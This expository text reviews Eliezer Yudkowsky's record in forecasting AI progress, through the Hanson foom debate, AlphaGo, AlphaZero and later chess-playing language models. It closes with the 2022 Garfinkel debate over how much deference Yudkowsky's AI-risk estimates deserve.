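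The comparison's treatment of simple designs is its most disputed part. Yudkowsky has said that he argued for general designs against Hanson, and that reality turned out to be "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because the language model GPT-3 was both simpler and more general than he had dared to suggest. He remembered arguing that people have no special part of the brain for designing cars, but the comparison does not find that argument in the debate. Some readers replied that his general position was clear enough without it. They thought that Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc implied that a system like GPT-3 should not work, and that this ought to count heavily against Hanson.

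In an exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky said that he had come off better than Hanson overall. He thought the success of DeepMind's Go programs had surprised people who shared Hanson's view. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* counts the debate against him. Another reader, replying to Yudkowsky's claim, argued that the debate could not count as a forecasting record because neither man had stated probabilities or said in advance how to settle the questions.

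The scores above depend partly on which claims a grader considers central. Yudkowsky's side of the debate is more informative about what kind of program would work, even though he rejected neural networks, while Hanson's is more informative about who would build it, what it would cost and how closely rivals would follow. Yudkowsky's warning depends mainly on the questions where Hanson's side is more informative, because an AI with close rivals and visible needs for chips and electricity would be less able to take the world by surprise.

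## Go, self-taught chess and language models that play chess, 2016 to 2026

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Google had bought DeepMind two years earlier. Yudkowsky took the result as support for his side of the 2008 debate, although he had bet thousands of dollars that Lee would win.

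### Why Deep Blue's method failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 30 in chess. Looking three moves ahead for each side means examining 250⁶ positions, or about 240 trillion. Perfect alpha-beta pruning would reduce that to about 31 million, which Deep Blue could have searched in less than a second.

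Scoring positions was the harder problem. A chess program can begin by counting the pieces, but in Go every stone is worth the same, and a group's survival may depend on a fight that starts forty moves later. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Go as so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it.

In 2006 the French researcher Rémi Coulom and others found a way to do without such rules. Their programs played a position out to the end many times, with mostly random moves, and counted how often each side won. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps:

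1. Start from the current position and follow the most promising moves already in the tree.
2. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree.
3. Play random moves from there until the game ends.
4. Update the win count of every move on the path.

In the first step, the program has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. One common rule gives each move a priority:

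Priority = *w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move, *w* is the number of wins that followed, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves, and *c* sets how much the program explores. With *c* = 1 and 100 tries so far, three moves might look like this:

| Move | Tries | Wins | Win rate | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
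| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.08 |

Move A has the best record, but the program tries C next because ten tries are little evidence of how good it is. If C keeps losing, its priority falls and the program returns to A and B. By 2013 programs of this kind could beat professionals who gave them a four-stone head start.

### How AlphaGo and its successors learned

AlphaGo added two neural networks to the search. DeepMind trained the first, the policy network, on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, until it predicted the human move 57 percent of the time. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind trained the second, the value network, on another 30 million positions to estimate who would win. During a match, the policy network directed the search towards plausible moves, and AlphaGo scored each new position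 by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result the following January. Against Lee Sedol, it won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* called this a milestone "a decade earlier than many predicted".

| Program | Learned from | Training time | Chips used in play | Result |
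|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Human games, then self-play | Several months | 48 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Self-play only | 3 days | 4 | Beat the 2016 version 100–0 |
| AlphaZero at chess, December 2017 | Self-play only | Ahead of Stockfish after 4 hours | 4 | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It began with a single network set at random, which gave both a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Before each move in a game against itself, it ran 1,600 search steps, which usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the choices of the search, and its estimate closer to the actual result. The better network made the next search stronger, and the cycle began again. Leaving out a small term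 that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large, training minimised

Loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* ln *p*

where *z* is the result of the game (+1 or −1), *v* is the network's estimate of it, *π* is the share of the search that went to each move, and *p* is the network's probability for that move. The first term is a squared error, like the Brier score, and the second is a logarithmic score. In effect, AlphaGo Zero became a strong player by learning to forecast its own games.

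AlphaGo Zero used the four chips listed in the table to play, but training took far more. DeepMind reported 4.9 million self-play games in the three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. Assuming 200 moves a game, that is about 390 million seconds of calculation, which would have required about 1,500 four-chip machines running for the full three days.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind gave it only the rules of chess, and used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 to train the network. Its score of 64 percent in the 100-game match corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points over Stockfish, then the leading free chess program. Critics objected that Stockfish had no library of openings and had to spend exactly one minute on each move. DeepMind ran a 1,000-game match under tournament time limits, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and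 lost 6, a lead of about 52 points.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Nobody could dismiss its play as "simply brute force", as Yudkowsky had dismissed Deep Blue's. But AlphaZero still relied on an enormous amount of calculation, most of which DeepMind did during training rather than during the match.

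### What forecasters expected of Go

After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted a machine of world-champion strength within ten years. He was right about the date but expected the machine to win by brute-force search. In 2014 Coulom guessed that it would take perhaps ten more years. That year Bostrom gave about the same estimate, assuming that programs would keep gaining roughly one amateur rank a year.

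Fan Hui's defeat broke that trend. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that a program would beat a professional quickly rose from about 30 to 90 percent. On the eve of the match with Lee, forecasters on Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 64 percent chance of winning, and those on a similar site, Good Judgment Open, gave it 65 percent.

### Yudkowsky's bet and the fourth game

When DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the result was a sign that superhuman AI was near, unlike Deep Blue's victory. He thought that existing algorithms might have captured something basic about how the brain learns. He suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in programming ability, short of human level. OpenAI's Codex, which was released in 2021 and could write short working programs from a description, roughly fits that suggestion.

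He still did not expect AlphaGo to beat Lee. In January 2017 the economist Caplan (2017) announced a bet with him on whether AI would end the world before 2030. Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. In a comment, Yudkowsky said he had lost two large bets in 2016, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election. He said he wanted to use Caplan's perfect betting record to save the world and warned readers not to treat the 2030 bet as a firm forecast.

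Yudkowsky said he had bet on the same side as the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. He later remembered them giving AlphaGo about a 20 percent chance of winning, a figure he had not disputed. Others pointed to the 65 percent forecast on Good Judgment Open, and he replied that he had meant the superforecasters, not everyone on the site. If 20 percent was his own estimate, his Brier score is 0.64, compared with 0.12 for a forecaster who said 65 percent (lower is better).

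His commentary during the match was much more confident. After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that he suspected Lee was far outclassed. Professionals had thought the games looked even, but he suggested that they could not read the board well enough to see Lee's chances shrinking. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it did not need to build a visible lead. "The human pros thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. Ha ha," he wrote. He compared looking for its errors to trying to spot an exploitable pattern in share prices by eye.

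Then Lee won the fourth game. According to Engadget's *Google AI finally loses to Go world champion* (2016), DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79 and did not detect how serious it was until move 87. Yudkowsky added a note to his post saying the loss at least partly invalidated it. He now thought the even-looking games might be a quirk of the search method, and he called AlphaGo "superhuman with bugs". He coined the term "Kasparov Window" for the range in which a machine is partly superhuman but still has flaws that a person can understand and exploit, and conceded that this range might be wider than he had thought.

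In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a free program much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. He slowly encircled KataGo's stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, and this superhuman program made mistakes that a good amateur could see. Researchers had found the trick by training a program to look for weaknesses.

Yudkowsky was roughly right about the margin. Early in the first game, he tweeted that a 3–2 score would surprise him most, because DeepMind had picked the date in advance and was unlikely to have reached exactly Lee's level by then. The same idea is behind his scale of intelligence running from the village idiot to Einstein. He wrote that machines had been about as good as the best human players for "a week in late January".

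### The 2017 essay and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky had already written in 2016 that AlphaGo fitted his side of the debate with Hanson. In October 2017, Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, made the case at more length:

- People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries. AlphaGo Zero discarded all of it and played better, although Hanson had expected such knowledge to matter more than a system's design.
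- One laboratory had pulled ahead without buying components from other companies.
- In two years Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to being far out of reach, and this had happened without any AI improving itself.

Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. But he argued that people also had everything they needed to learn Go, and it still took them centuries. He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money on it, "because reality held a more extreme position than I did".

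Someone who loses a bet can still gain support for their theory, as Ruth did with the baking robot, but only if the other side gave what happened a lower probability than they did. Hanson had published no probability for AlphaGo's victory, so we can't tell whether he would have done worse than Yudkowsky.

Hanson replied that computer scientists had long had simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. In his experience, most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the hard part. He had never claimed that all the simple tools had been found, so he thought finding another was weak evidence either way. He thought human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

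He had made the related argument in 2016 that a single product can improve suddenly because of one team's secret idea, but a general AI would need as wide a range of skills as a whole nation, and nations improve steadily. He asked for a data set of software projects showing that AI behaved differently. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* also lists single innovations that greatly improve a system among the things that could change his mind. AlphaGo Zero looks like such an innovation, but only within the game of Go.

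Yudkowsky thought that others might be unable to match AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. Both obstacles were real, but they delayed the first competitor in Go by only about seven months. In May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a reconstruction that had won every game against four leading Korean professionals. Volunteers copied AlphaZero's method in a free chess program, Leela Chess Zero, and *Chessformer* (2026) reports that later versions have beaten Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

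### Were games the exception?

Games suit this kind of learning unusually well. The rules are exact, a program can play millions of games quickly and cheaply, and the result of each game is clear. A company can't learn to run a hospital this way, because it can't run millions of hospitals for practice.

Yudkowsky's comparison between three days and several centuries also depends on this. A professional who played 1,000 games a year for fifty years would play 50,000 games, so AlphaGo Zero had about a hundred careers' worth of practice. It learned quickly because thousands of its games ran at once, and it probably learned less from each game than a person does. Faster thinking would help much less in work where every trial takes months.

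Under Hanson's reply, a reader said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI systems kept becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Good evidence of this appeared over the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, commented under the forum copy of Yudkowsky's essay that much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, since a simple, standard network with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs.

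Yudkowsky was right that simple designs would succeed beyond games, but language models did not discard human knowledge. Self-play returned in subjects where a computer can check the answer. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's training method with a language model, using a proof checker in place of the rules of Go. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its language model had still learned first from text written by people.

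### "There's No Fire Alarm"

A week before the AlphaGo Zero essay, Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish, and that there will never be one for general AI.

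Yudkowsky argued that even experts close to a breakthrough often can't tell that it is near. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Yudkowsky wrote that progress depends on whoever knows most, so people with average knowledge of a field have even less chance of predicting when a breakthrough will come. He thought confident forecasts were rarely possible more than a year or two ahead.

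At a conference, he had asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. At the time, programs scored 50 to 60 percent. The second prediction was correct, but programs passed 80 percent in the middle of 2019, less than a year after the two years ended.

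Yudkowsky also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people within 44 years, and a 50% chance that all jobs could be automated within 121 years. He took the gap as a sign that the researchers had no real model of the future. Commenters pointed out that those asked about jobs had first answered questions about several specific occupations, which may have led them to give a later date.

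The history of chess counts against his general claim. Most of the guesses at the 1982 tournament were roughly right, because programs improved steadily. Go programs had also improved steadily, but the trend misled people. Whether experts can predict when a milestone will come seems to depend on whether existing methods are enough to reach it, which is often unclear beforehand. News of Fan Hui's defeat did warn the public about six weeks before the match with Lee.

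Yudkowsky's claim that there would be no agreed signal of AGI's approach has held up better. He wrote that Deep Blue had mostly shown that chess was easier than people thought, and that AlphaGo, which came from more general techniques, might be an early sign of AGI, though nobody could prove it. A month after Lee's defeat, the New York Times published *When Is the Singularity?* (Markoff, 2016), which called it a misconception that computers will surpass people within many of our lifetimes. The reference page *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as proposed signals that AI has since passed without general agreement that AGI was imminent.

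But Yudkowsky also expected people to stay embarrassed about short timelines, though he allowed in the essay that the signs might become blatant enough to change this "very soon before the end". Prominent researchers now discuss AGI within a few years without embarrassment, as Legg does with his even odds for 2028. Yudkowsky will have been right about this too if AGI arrives soon, but not if it takes another thirty years.

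### Language models at the chessboard

Language models can discuss chess fluently as well as play it, whereas AlphaZero could only play it. Their developers did not build them for chess, but their training data includes many game records and books about the game. In a typical test, the model receives the position as a line of text and has to write its next move, working out which moves are legal as well as which is best.

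An early success came in 2023 with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026) gives a rating of about 1,800. This model continued the text it received, so a tester could get moves from it by giving it the beginning of a game record. Models trained as chat assistants did much worse. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. The models could ask for a list of legal moves, but those without special training in reasoning won fewer than 1 percent of their games and lost 72 percent by failing to give a valid answer. Reasoning models won 45 percent. OpenAI's o3 won every game at its medium setting. At its low setting, it had a rating of 758 on chess.com's scale, a little above the average player there.

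In August 2025 Google's data science site Kaggle held a chess tournament between language models, and o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200. Saplin's *Can LLMs Play Chess?* reports that by September GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player.

Kaggle then ran a larger competition in which every pair of models played 40 games. A model that gave four illegal answers in a row lost the game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports leading models' ratings as of February 2026, on a scale that sets the weakest model at 0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 1,325, o3 had 1,009, the newer GPT-5.2 had 933, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. At those ratings, Claude would score about one point in 500 games against Gemini.

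The newest ratings are much higher. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play 32 games against chess programs of known strength. They did not test the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

| Player | Rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| o3, low setting, 2025 | 758 | chess.com |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, October 2026 | 2,071 | Lichess |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 2,201 | Lichess |
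| Median grandmaster | 2,730 | Lichess |
| Stockfish 17.1, March 2026 | 3,653 | Computer rating list |

The scales differ, so the gaps between rows are only approximate. If the gap between Gemini and Stockfish were accurate, Gemini would score about one point in 4,000 games.

Ratings also depend heavily on the testing method. On ChessBench, another test, the same Gemini model was rated only 1,149 in July 2026, and even the best model forfeited up to 8.5 percent of its games by making illegal moves. A person who has learned the rules hardly ever loses that way. Gemini also makes too many ordinary mistakes. Bhaskar and colleagues found that its move avoided a serious mistake in 89 percent of 1,000 positions from human games. If that risk were independent for each move, Gemini would avoid serious mistakes throughout a 40-move game about once in a hundred games (0.89⁴⁰).

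The same paper introduces QUEEN, a small language model with a rating of 2,697, close to grandmaster level. Its designers connected a general language model to Leela Chess Zero's network and used Stockfish to filter the training material. Without Leela's network, an early version lost every game, so QUEEN's strength is weak evidence of what a general model can do by itself. A second team's paper, *CHSM8* (2026), rated QUEEN at 2,354 and found that 6 to 11 percent of its answers were missing or illegal.

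A general model can also write a chess program. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) measured the playing strength of programs that AI coding agents had written, and the best reached a rating of about 2,096. That is close to the rating of the strongest language models when they choose the moves themselves, and a conventional program does not make illegal moves.

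### Chess as a measure of general ability

Chess still tests whether a model can keep an exact picture of a changing situation over dozens of turns, and illegal moves show when it has lost track. Models need the same skill for long office tasks. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses newly generated positions to test planning and spatial reasoning, though Epoch AI calls the broader significance of chess "low". In December 2025 the best model solved fewer than 40 percent of the puzzles, while five experienced human players solved between 40 and 75 percent on samples.

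The Game Arena results support that judgment. Claude Opus 4.5 finished near the bottom at chess when it was among the best models in the world at programming, and GPT-5.2 finished below the older o3. In early 2026, chess rankings were a very poor guide to which AI systems were most useful for other work.

Kasparov once linked beating him at chess with writing the best plays. Language models can now write a passable play, but Kasparov, now 63, would very likely win a chess game against any of the models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested.

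## The 2022 dispute over what Yudkowsky's record shows

Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity", published on April 1, 2022, badly frightened some readers. In it he called survival unattainable but gave no substantial new argument. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought the reaction showed how readily people adopted Yudkowsky's beliefs because they were his, and doubted that the same essay by anyone else would have had nearly as much effect. A few years earlier, Garfinkel had read old mailing lists and white papers and came to think that Yudkowsky's record was worse than its reputation. He made that case on June 19, 2022, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*.

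By then Yudkowsky had set out his reasons in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". According to Future Matters, a newsletter about the long-term future, he argued that people must align a powerful AI on the first try and within a limited time, and that no existing approach has any hope of working. Garfinkel mostly left such arguments aside and wrote about deference, which Cotton-Barratt (2022) defines in *Deferring* as adopting someone else's view on a question instead of your own, or instead of taking the time to form one.

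### Garfinkel's argument and his six examples

Garfinkel's argument runs as follows:

1. People who have not studied AI risk reasonably give weight to those who have.
2. Yudkowsky has probably thought about it for longer than anyone else, and he and Bostrom did the most to develop and spread the concern.
3. However, he has repeatedly made dramatic forecasts about technology with too much confidence.
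4. He has shown little sign of learning from his misses, and tends to write as if his forecasting record were very good.
5. These faults at least offset his long experience.
6. His estimate of the risk therefore deserves no more weight than that of any other able person who has spent a lot of time on the subject.

Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, and called even that extremely high. He did not tell readers to ignore Yudkowsky or to stop worrying. He feared that inflated estimates would harm people's mental health, make their movement look like a cult and lead them to neglect other dangers.

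He gave six examples:

- **Nanotechnology (1999).** Yudkowsky expected it by 2010, with human extinction as the default result.
- **His own team (2001).** He thought it would probably build a superhuman AI around 2008 or 2010.
- **A sudden jump (2008).** He was confident that AI would surge ahead in one place without much computing power.
- **The case for AI risk (early 2010s).** He treated arguments with important gaps as close to decisive, and later recalled having put the chance of doom at around 50 percent.
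- **Coherence arguments (mid-2010s).** He relied on a mathematical argument that other researchers later found weak.
- **His record.** He did not appear to have taken these errors into account.

Garfinkel considered the forecasts about nanotechnology and the team fairly clear-cut, and accepted that readers could dispute the three examples that followed.

The coherence argument starts from an agent with inconsistent preferences, such as one that prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can offer it three swaps in turn and leave it with the fruit it started with and three pennies fewer. An agent that nobody can exploit in such ways must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some quantity. Yudkowsky used this idea to introduce the dangers of advanced AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher,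 objected that the mathematics does not specify the quantity. Any behaviour maximises some quantity, such as one that is highest when the agent does exactly what it did. The theorem alone therefore does not imply that an AI will seize resources or resist being switched off.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked but argued that the selection was justified because many of his readers already respected Yudkowsky highly and Yudkowsky often advertised his own successes. A reader of *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, the LessWrong copy of the post, asked why he hadn't chosen a fair set instead. Garfinkel also admitted that he was summarising some long works from memory or without having read them fully, and thought there was about a 50 percent chance that he would want to correct something.

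Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky had thought it at least plausible that economic output would rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. That was Hanson's figure, and Yudkowsky had largely rejected it. Garfinkel quoted Yudkowsky's answer in a footnote and argued, correctly, that even ten orders of magnitude would be an extreme prediction. But his main text made Yudkowsky's position look more extreme than it was.

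### Do the errors of a twenty-year-old count?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's old school essays. At school, Habryka himself had believed that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. He wrote that people could criticise Yudkowsky this way only because Yudkowsky had been honest enough to write down his opinions, which he had since disowned.

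Habryka also pointed out that the quotation from the 2001 forecast omitted the next sentence, which calls the dates "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Habryka read the range of 2005 to 2020 as something like a 70 percent interval. That gives a Brier score of 0.49, compared with 0.81 if Yudkowsky was 90 percent sure. This is still worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent, but much less damning.

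Garfinkel replied that a school essay usually repeats views picked up from other people, whereas Yudkowsky had reached an unusual conclusion after long thought, and it helped persuade him to found an organisation and devote years to it. He added that the forecast resembled Yudkowsky's present one, since both expected a new technology to kill everyone soon. Another commenter said that disowning an opinion does not remove a bad prediction from the record. Habryka answered that the disavowal was still relevant, because people should trust a forecaster more if he visibly learns from a mistake.

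How much an old error matters depends on how likely the person is to have kept the habits that caused it. Take again the reader who thinks a forecaster equally likely to be sound or overconfident, and for whom one failed 90 percent prediction cuts the chance that she is sound to 20 percent. If the failure is 23 years old, let *s* be the chance that she still forecasts in the same way, and suppose that otherwise the reader goes back to even odds. Then

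Chance that she is sound now = 0.2*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*)

The result is 26 percent when *s* is 80 percent and 44 percent when *s* is 20 percent. The old failure hardly matters in the second case, but only a reader who thinks the forecaster has changed completely can ignore it.

Yudkowsky's later statements are the best guide to *s*. He changed a great deal after 2002, when he gave up his plan to build AI as fast as possible and began to write about errors of reasoning. But he was 29 when he argued for a sudden jump in the 2008 debate with Hanson, and had already written at length about overconfidence. In 2016, at 36, he mocked the Go professionals who thought AlphaGo was making mistakes, and had to qualify his post when AlphaGo lost the fourth game. The Go example, which Garfinkel did not use, is better evidence of a lasting habit than anything Yudkowsky wrote in 1999.

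Garfinkel and Habryka also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had acknowledged his early mistakes. Garfinkel said he had looked for a statement of what Yudkowsky had learned from believing for years that nanotechnology would soon kill everyone, but had not found one. Habryka pointed to an essay in dialogue form in which Yudkowsky discusses "a certain teenaged futurist", plainly himself. In 1999 Yudkowsky had given 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to surpass people, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. In the essay, he credits his younger self with being wrong in a way that he could notice, unlike forecasters who hide behind very wide ranges of dates. He also writes that almost nobody in 1999 attached probabilities to such forecasts, because he had not yet told them to. A commenter replied that Hanson had been writing about betting on scientific theories since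 1990.

Garfinkel's sixth example is overstated, because the dialogue shows that Yudkowsky had publicly admitted the dates were wrong and given some reasons. But he had not explained how the experience affected his confidence that another new technology would be fatal, which was the lesson Garfinkel had looked for.

### Originality and accuracy

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, downvoted the post. He agreed that people put too much weight on Yudkowsky's views and that there was a good case that he was overconfident. But he thought it plainly false that Yudkowsky deserved no more deference than other people who had studied AI risk. In a new field, Ngo wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that most of the others had no embarrassing record because they had made no big claims, often because they had not come up with the important ideas. He also thought readers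 underestimated how many foolish things they would have said in Yudkowsky's position.

Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. He gave the example of a person who said in 2020 that there was a 50 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most people raised their estimates, though not nearly to 50 percent. The person had seen something that others had missed, but that didn't make 50 percent a good estimate. The five years have since passed without such a war, so the 50 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, and a 5 percent forecast would get 0.0025.

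Ngo's point about people who make no claims is harder to answer. If critics only count mistakes, anyone who publishes nothing looks perfect, and readers have to guess how well that person would have done. Many well-known AI researchers and futurists have also predicted dates that turned out to be wrong, so there is little reason to assume that a silent expert would have been accurate. Garfinkel compared Yudkowsky's known errors with the unknown accuracy of "anyone else who is smart", and did not show that the others would have done better.

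Ngo added that some people look well calibrated because they have adjusted their estimates towards everyone else's, and that deferring to them recirculates the same opinions and reduces the influence of people who work out their own positions and state them boldly.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, defended him for taking AI risk seriously when almost nobody else did. Garfinkel had cited a survey in which AI safety researchers gave less weight to Yudkowsky's kind of catastrophe than they had when they entered the field. Branwen argued that these researchers' organisations would not have existed without Yudkowsky, and that anyone who counted their small move away from his views should also count the much larger move towards them that had created the field.

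Garfinkel agreed that this was an important point in Yudkowsky's favour. But the growth of the field mainly shows that Yudkowsky identified a question worth studying, and its members disagree widely about the size of the risk. He also had help from Bostrom. One commenter cited a December 1998 message in which Bostrom told him that a highly intelligent AI need not be motivated to act morally. Yudkowsky was then arguing that it would be good to let a superintelligence choose its own morality, so Bostrom was ahead of him on one of the most important ideas in the case Yudkowsky later made famous.

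### How much the exact probability matters

Ngo thought that deference was mostly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities mattered much less. Shah replied that this might be true for researchers, but that people who have to make decisions need probabilities. One of his examples was spending to prevent a pandemic from causing human extinction. This spending only helps if AI does not kill everyone anyway, so its value has to be multiplied by the chance that people survive AI.

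| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of the pandemic work's value that remains |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% |

Shah used 99.99 percent as Yudkowsky's estimate, though he had heard it only second-hand. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95 percent, and that 99.99 percent left out the possibility that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. Even the difference between 5 and 95 percent changes the value of the work by a factor of 19.

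Ngo gave a calculation of his own. Imagine an organisation set up to support Yudkowsky's research, which is valuable mainly if a few of his key claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives them 90 percent and Ngo gives them 10. A funder who thinks Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be cuts his figure to 45 percent, then gives him 30 percent of the weight and Ngo the rest:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

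That is about double Ngo's own figure, but he thought the difference too small to decide most grants. Shah objected that the method covers only whether the claims are true and leaves out how much good the work would do if they were. A supporter of a health programme might be 70 percent sure that it works and a critic 50 percent sure, yet they could still disagree widely about its value.

The disagreement led Ngo to propose a different kind of deference in July. *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022) suggests that people who can't merge several experts' views into one should work out what to do under each view, then give each view a share of their money or time. A forecasting record is then useful mainly as a sign of whether somebody's advice is good. If an expert forecast AI progress perfectly but believed that nobody could change the outcome, his forecasts wouldn't help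 a funder decide what to do.

Shah found the model reasonable but noted that someone still has to set the shares. Cutting one expert's share from 50 to 30 percent moves a fifth of the budget, and Garfinkel's examples are relevant to that choice. Dividing a budget also does little to help someone who wants to know whether to expect to live to old age, because that person needs the best available probability.

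### What Garfinkel changed and what he kept

After the discussion, Garfinkel posted a long comment on what he had got right and wrong. He conceded that the post did little to weigh Yudkowsky's errors against his experience, and that readers could fairly consider its central claim about deference poorly supported. He said he would either defend the claim properly or present the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

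He also explained that he had chosen the examples when he planned to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He had picked the cases that came to mind, and when he realised he could not show they were representative, he dropped the argument but kept the cases. Shah and Habryka had persuaded him in their replies that Yudkowsky's coherence arguments could be read more favourably, and he said he would add caveats to the example about them or remove it.

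He criticized Yudkowsky for being very confident about sudden jumps in AI ability before anyone had properly examined the arguments for slower progress. He clarified that he was not claiming researchers had agreed that such jumps won't happen.

Garfinkel still thought that the record suggested "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions", and that people should openly discuss the records of influential thinkers. He also stood by his view that pioneers are not always the best judges of their own ideas, because they may be attached to them and because people can reach an idea early by being more confident than the evidence allows. He contrasted Yudkowsky with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who was at first fairly dismissive of AI risk but later changed his mind and published an analysis of why he had been wrong. Garfinkel thought this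 could count in favour of Karnofsky's future judgment.

Future Matters broadly agreed with Garfinkel's conclusions and suspected that a more systematic study would support them, but found some of the objections to his method plausible. Ngo and Garfinkel both recommended Paul Christiano's newly published response to "A List of Lethalities". Christiano agreed that catastrophically dangerous AI could arrive soon and without warning, and that no current safety approach would work without major improvement. But he thought Yudkowsky was wrong to conclude that nobody would solve alignment just because an easy solution was hard to find. Comparing the two essays shows where Christiano's and Yudkowsky's estimates differ, which a list of old forecasts would not reveal.

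### When an error about nanotechnology bears on AI

A failed forecast is evidence about a later one if both depend on the same assumption or habit of mind. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast depended partly on facts about chemistry and microscopes that have no bearing on AI. But recent news also seemed so promising to him that he dismissed a trend pointing to 2035. Someone who dismissed a trend in AI for the same reason would also expect AI too soon.

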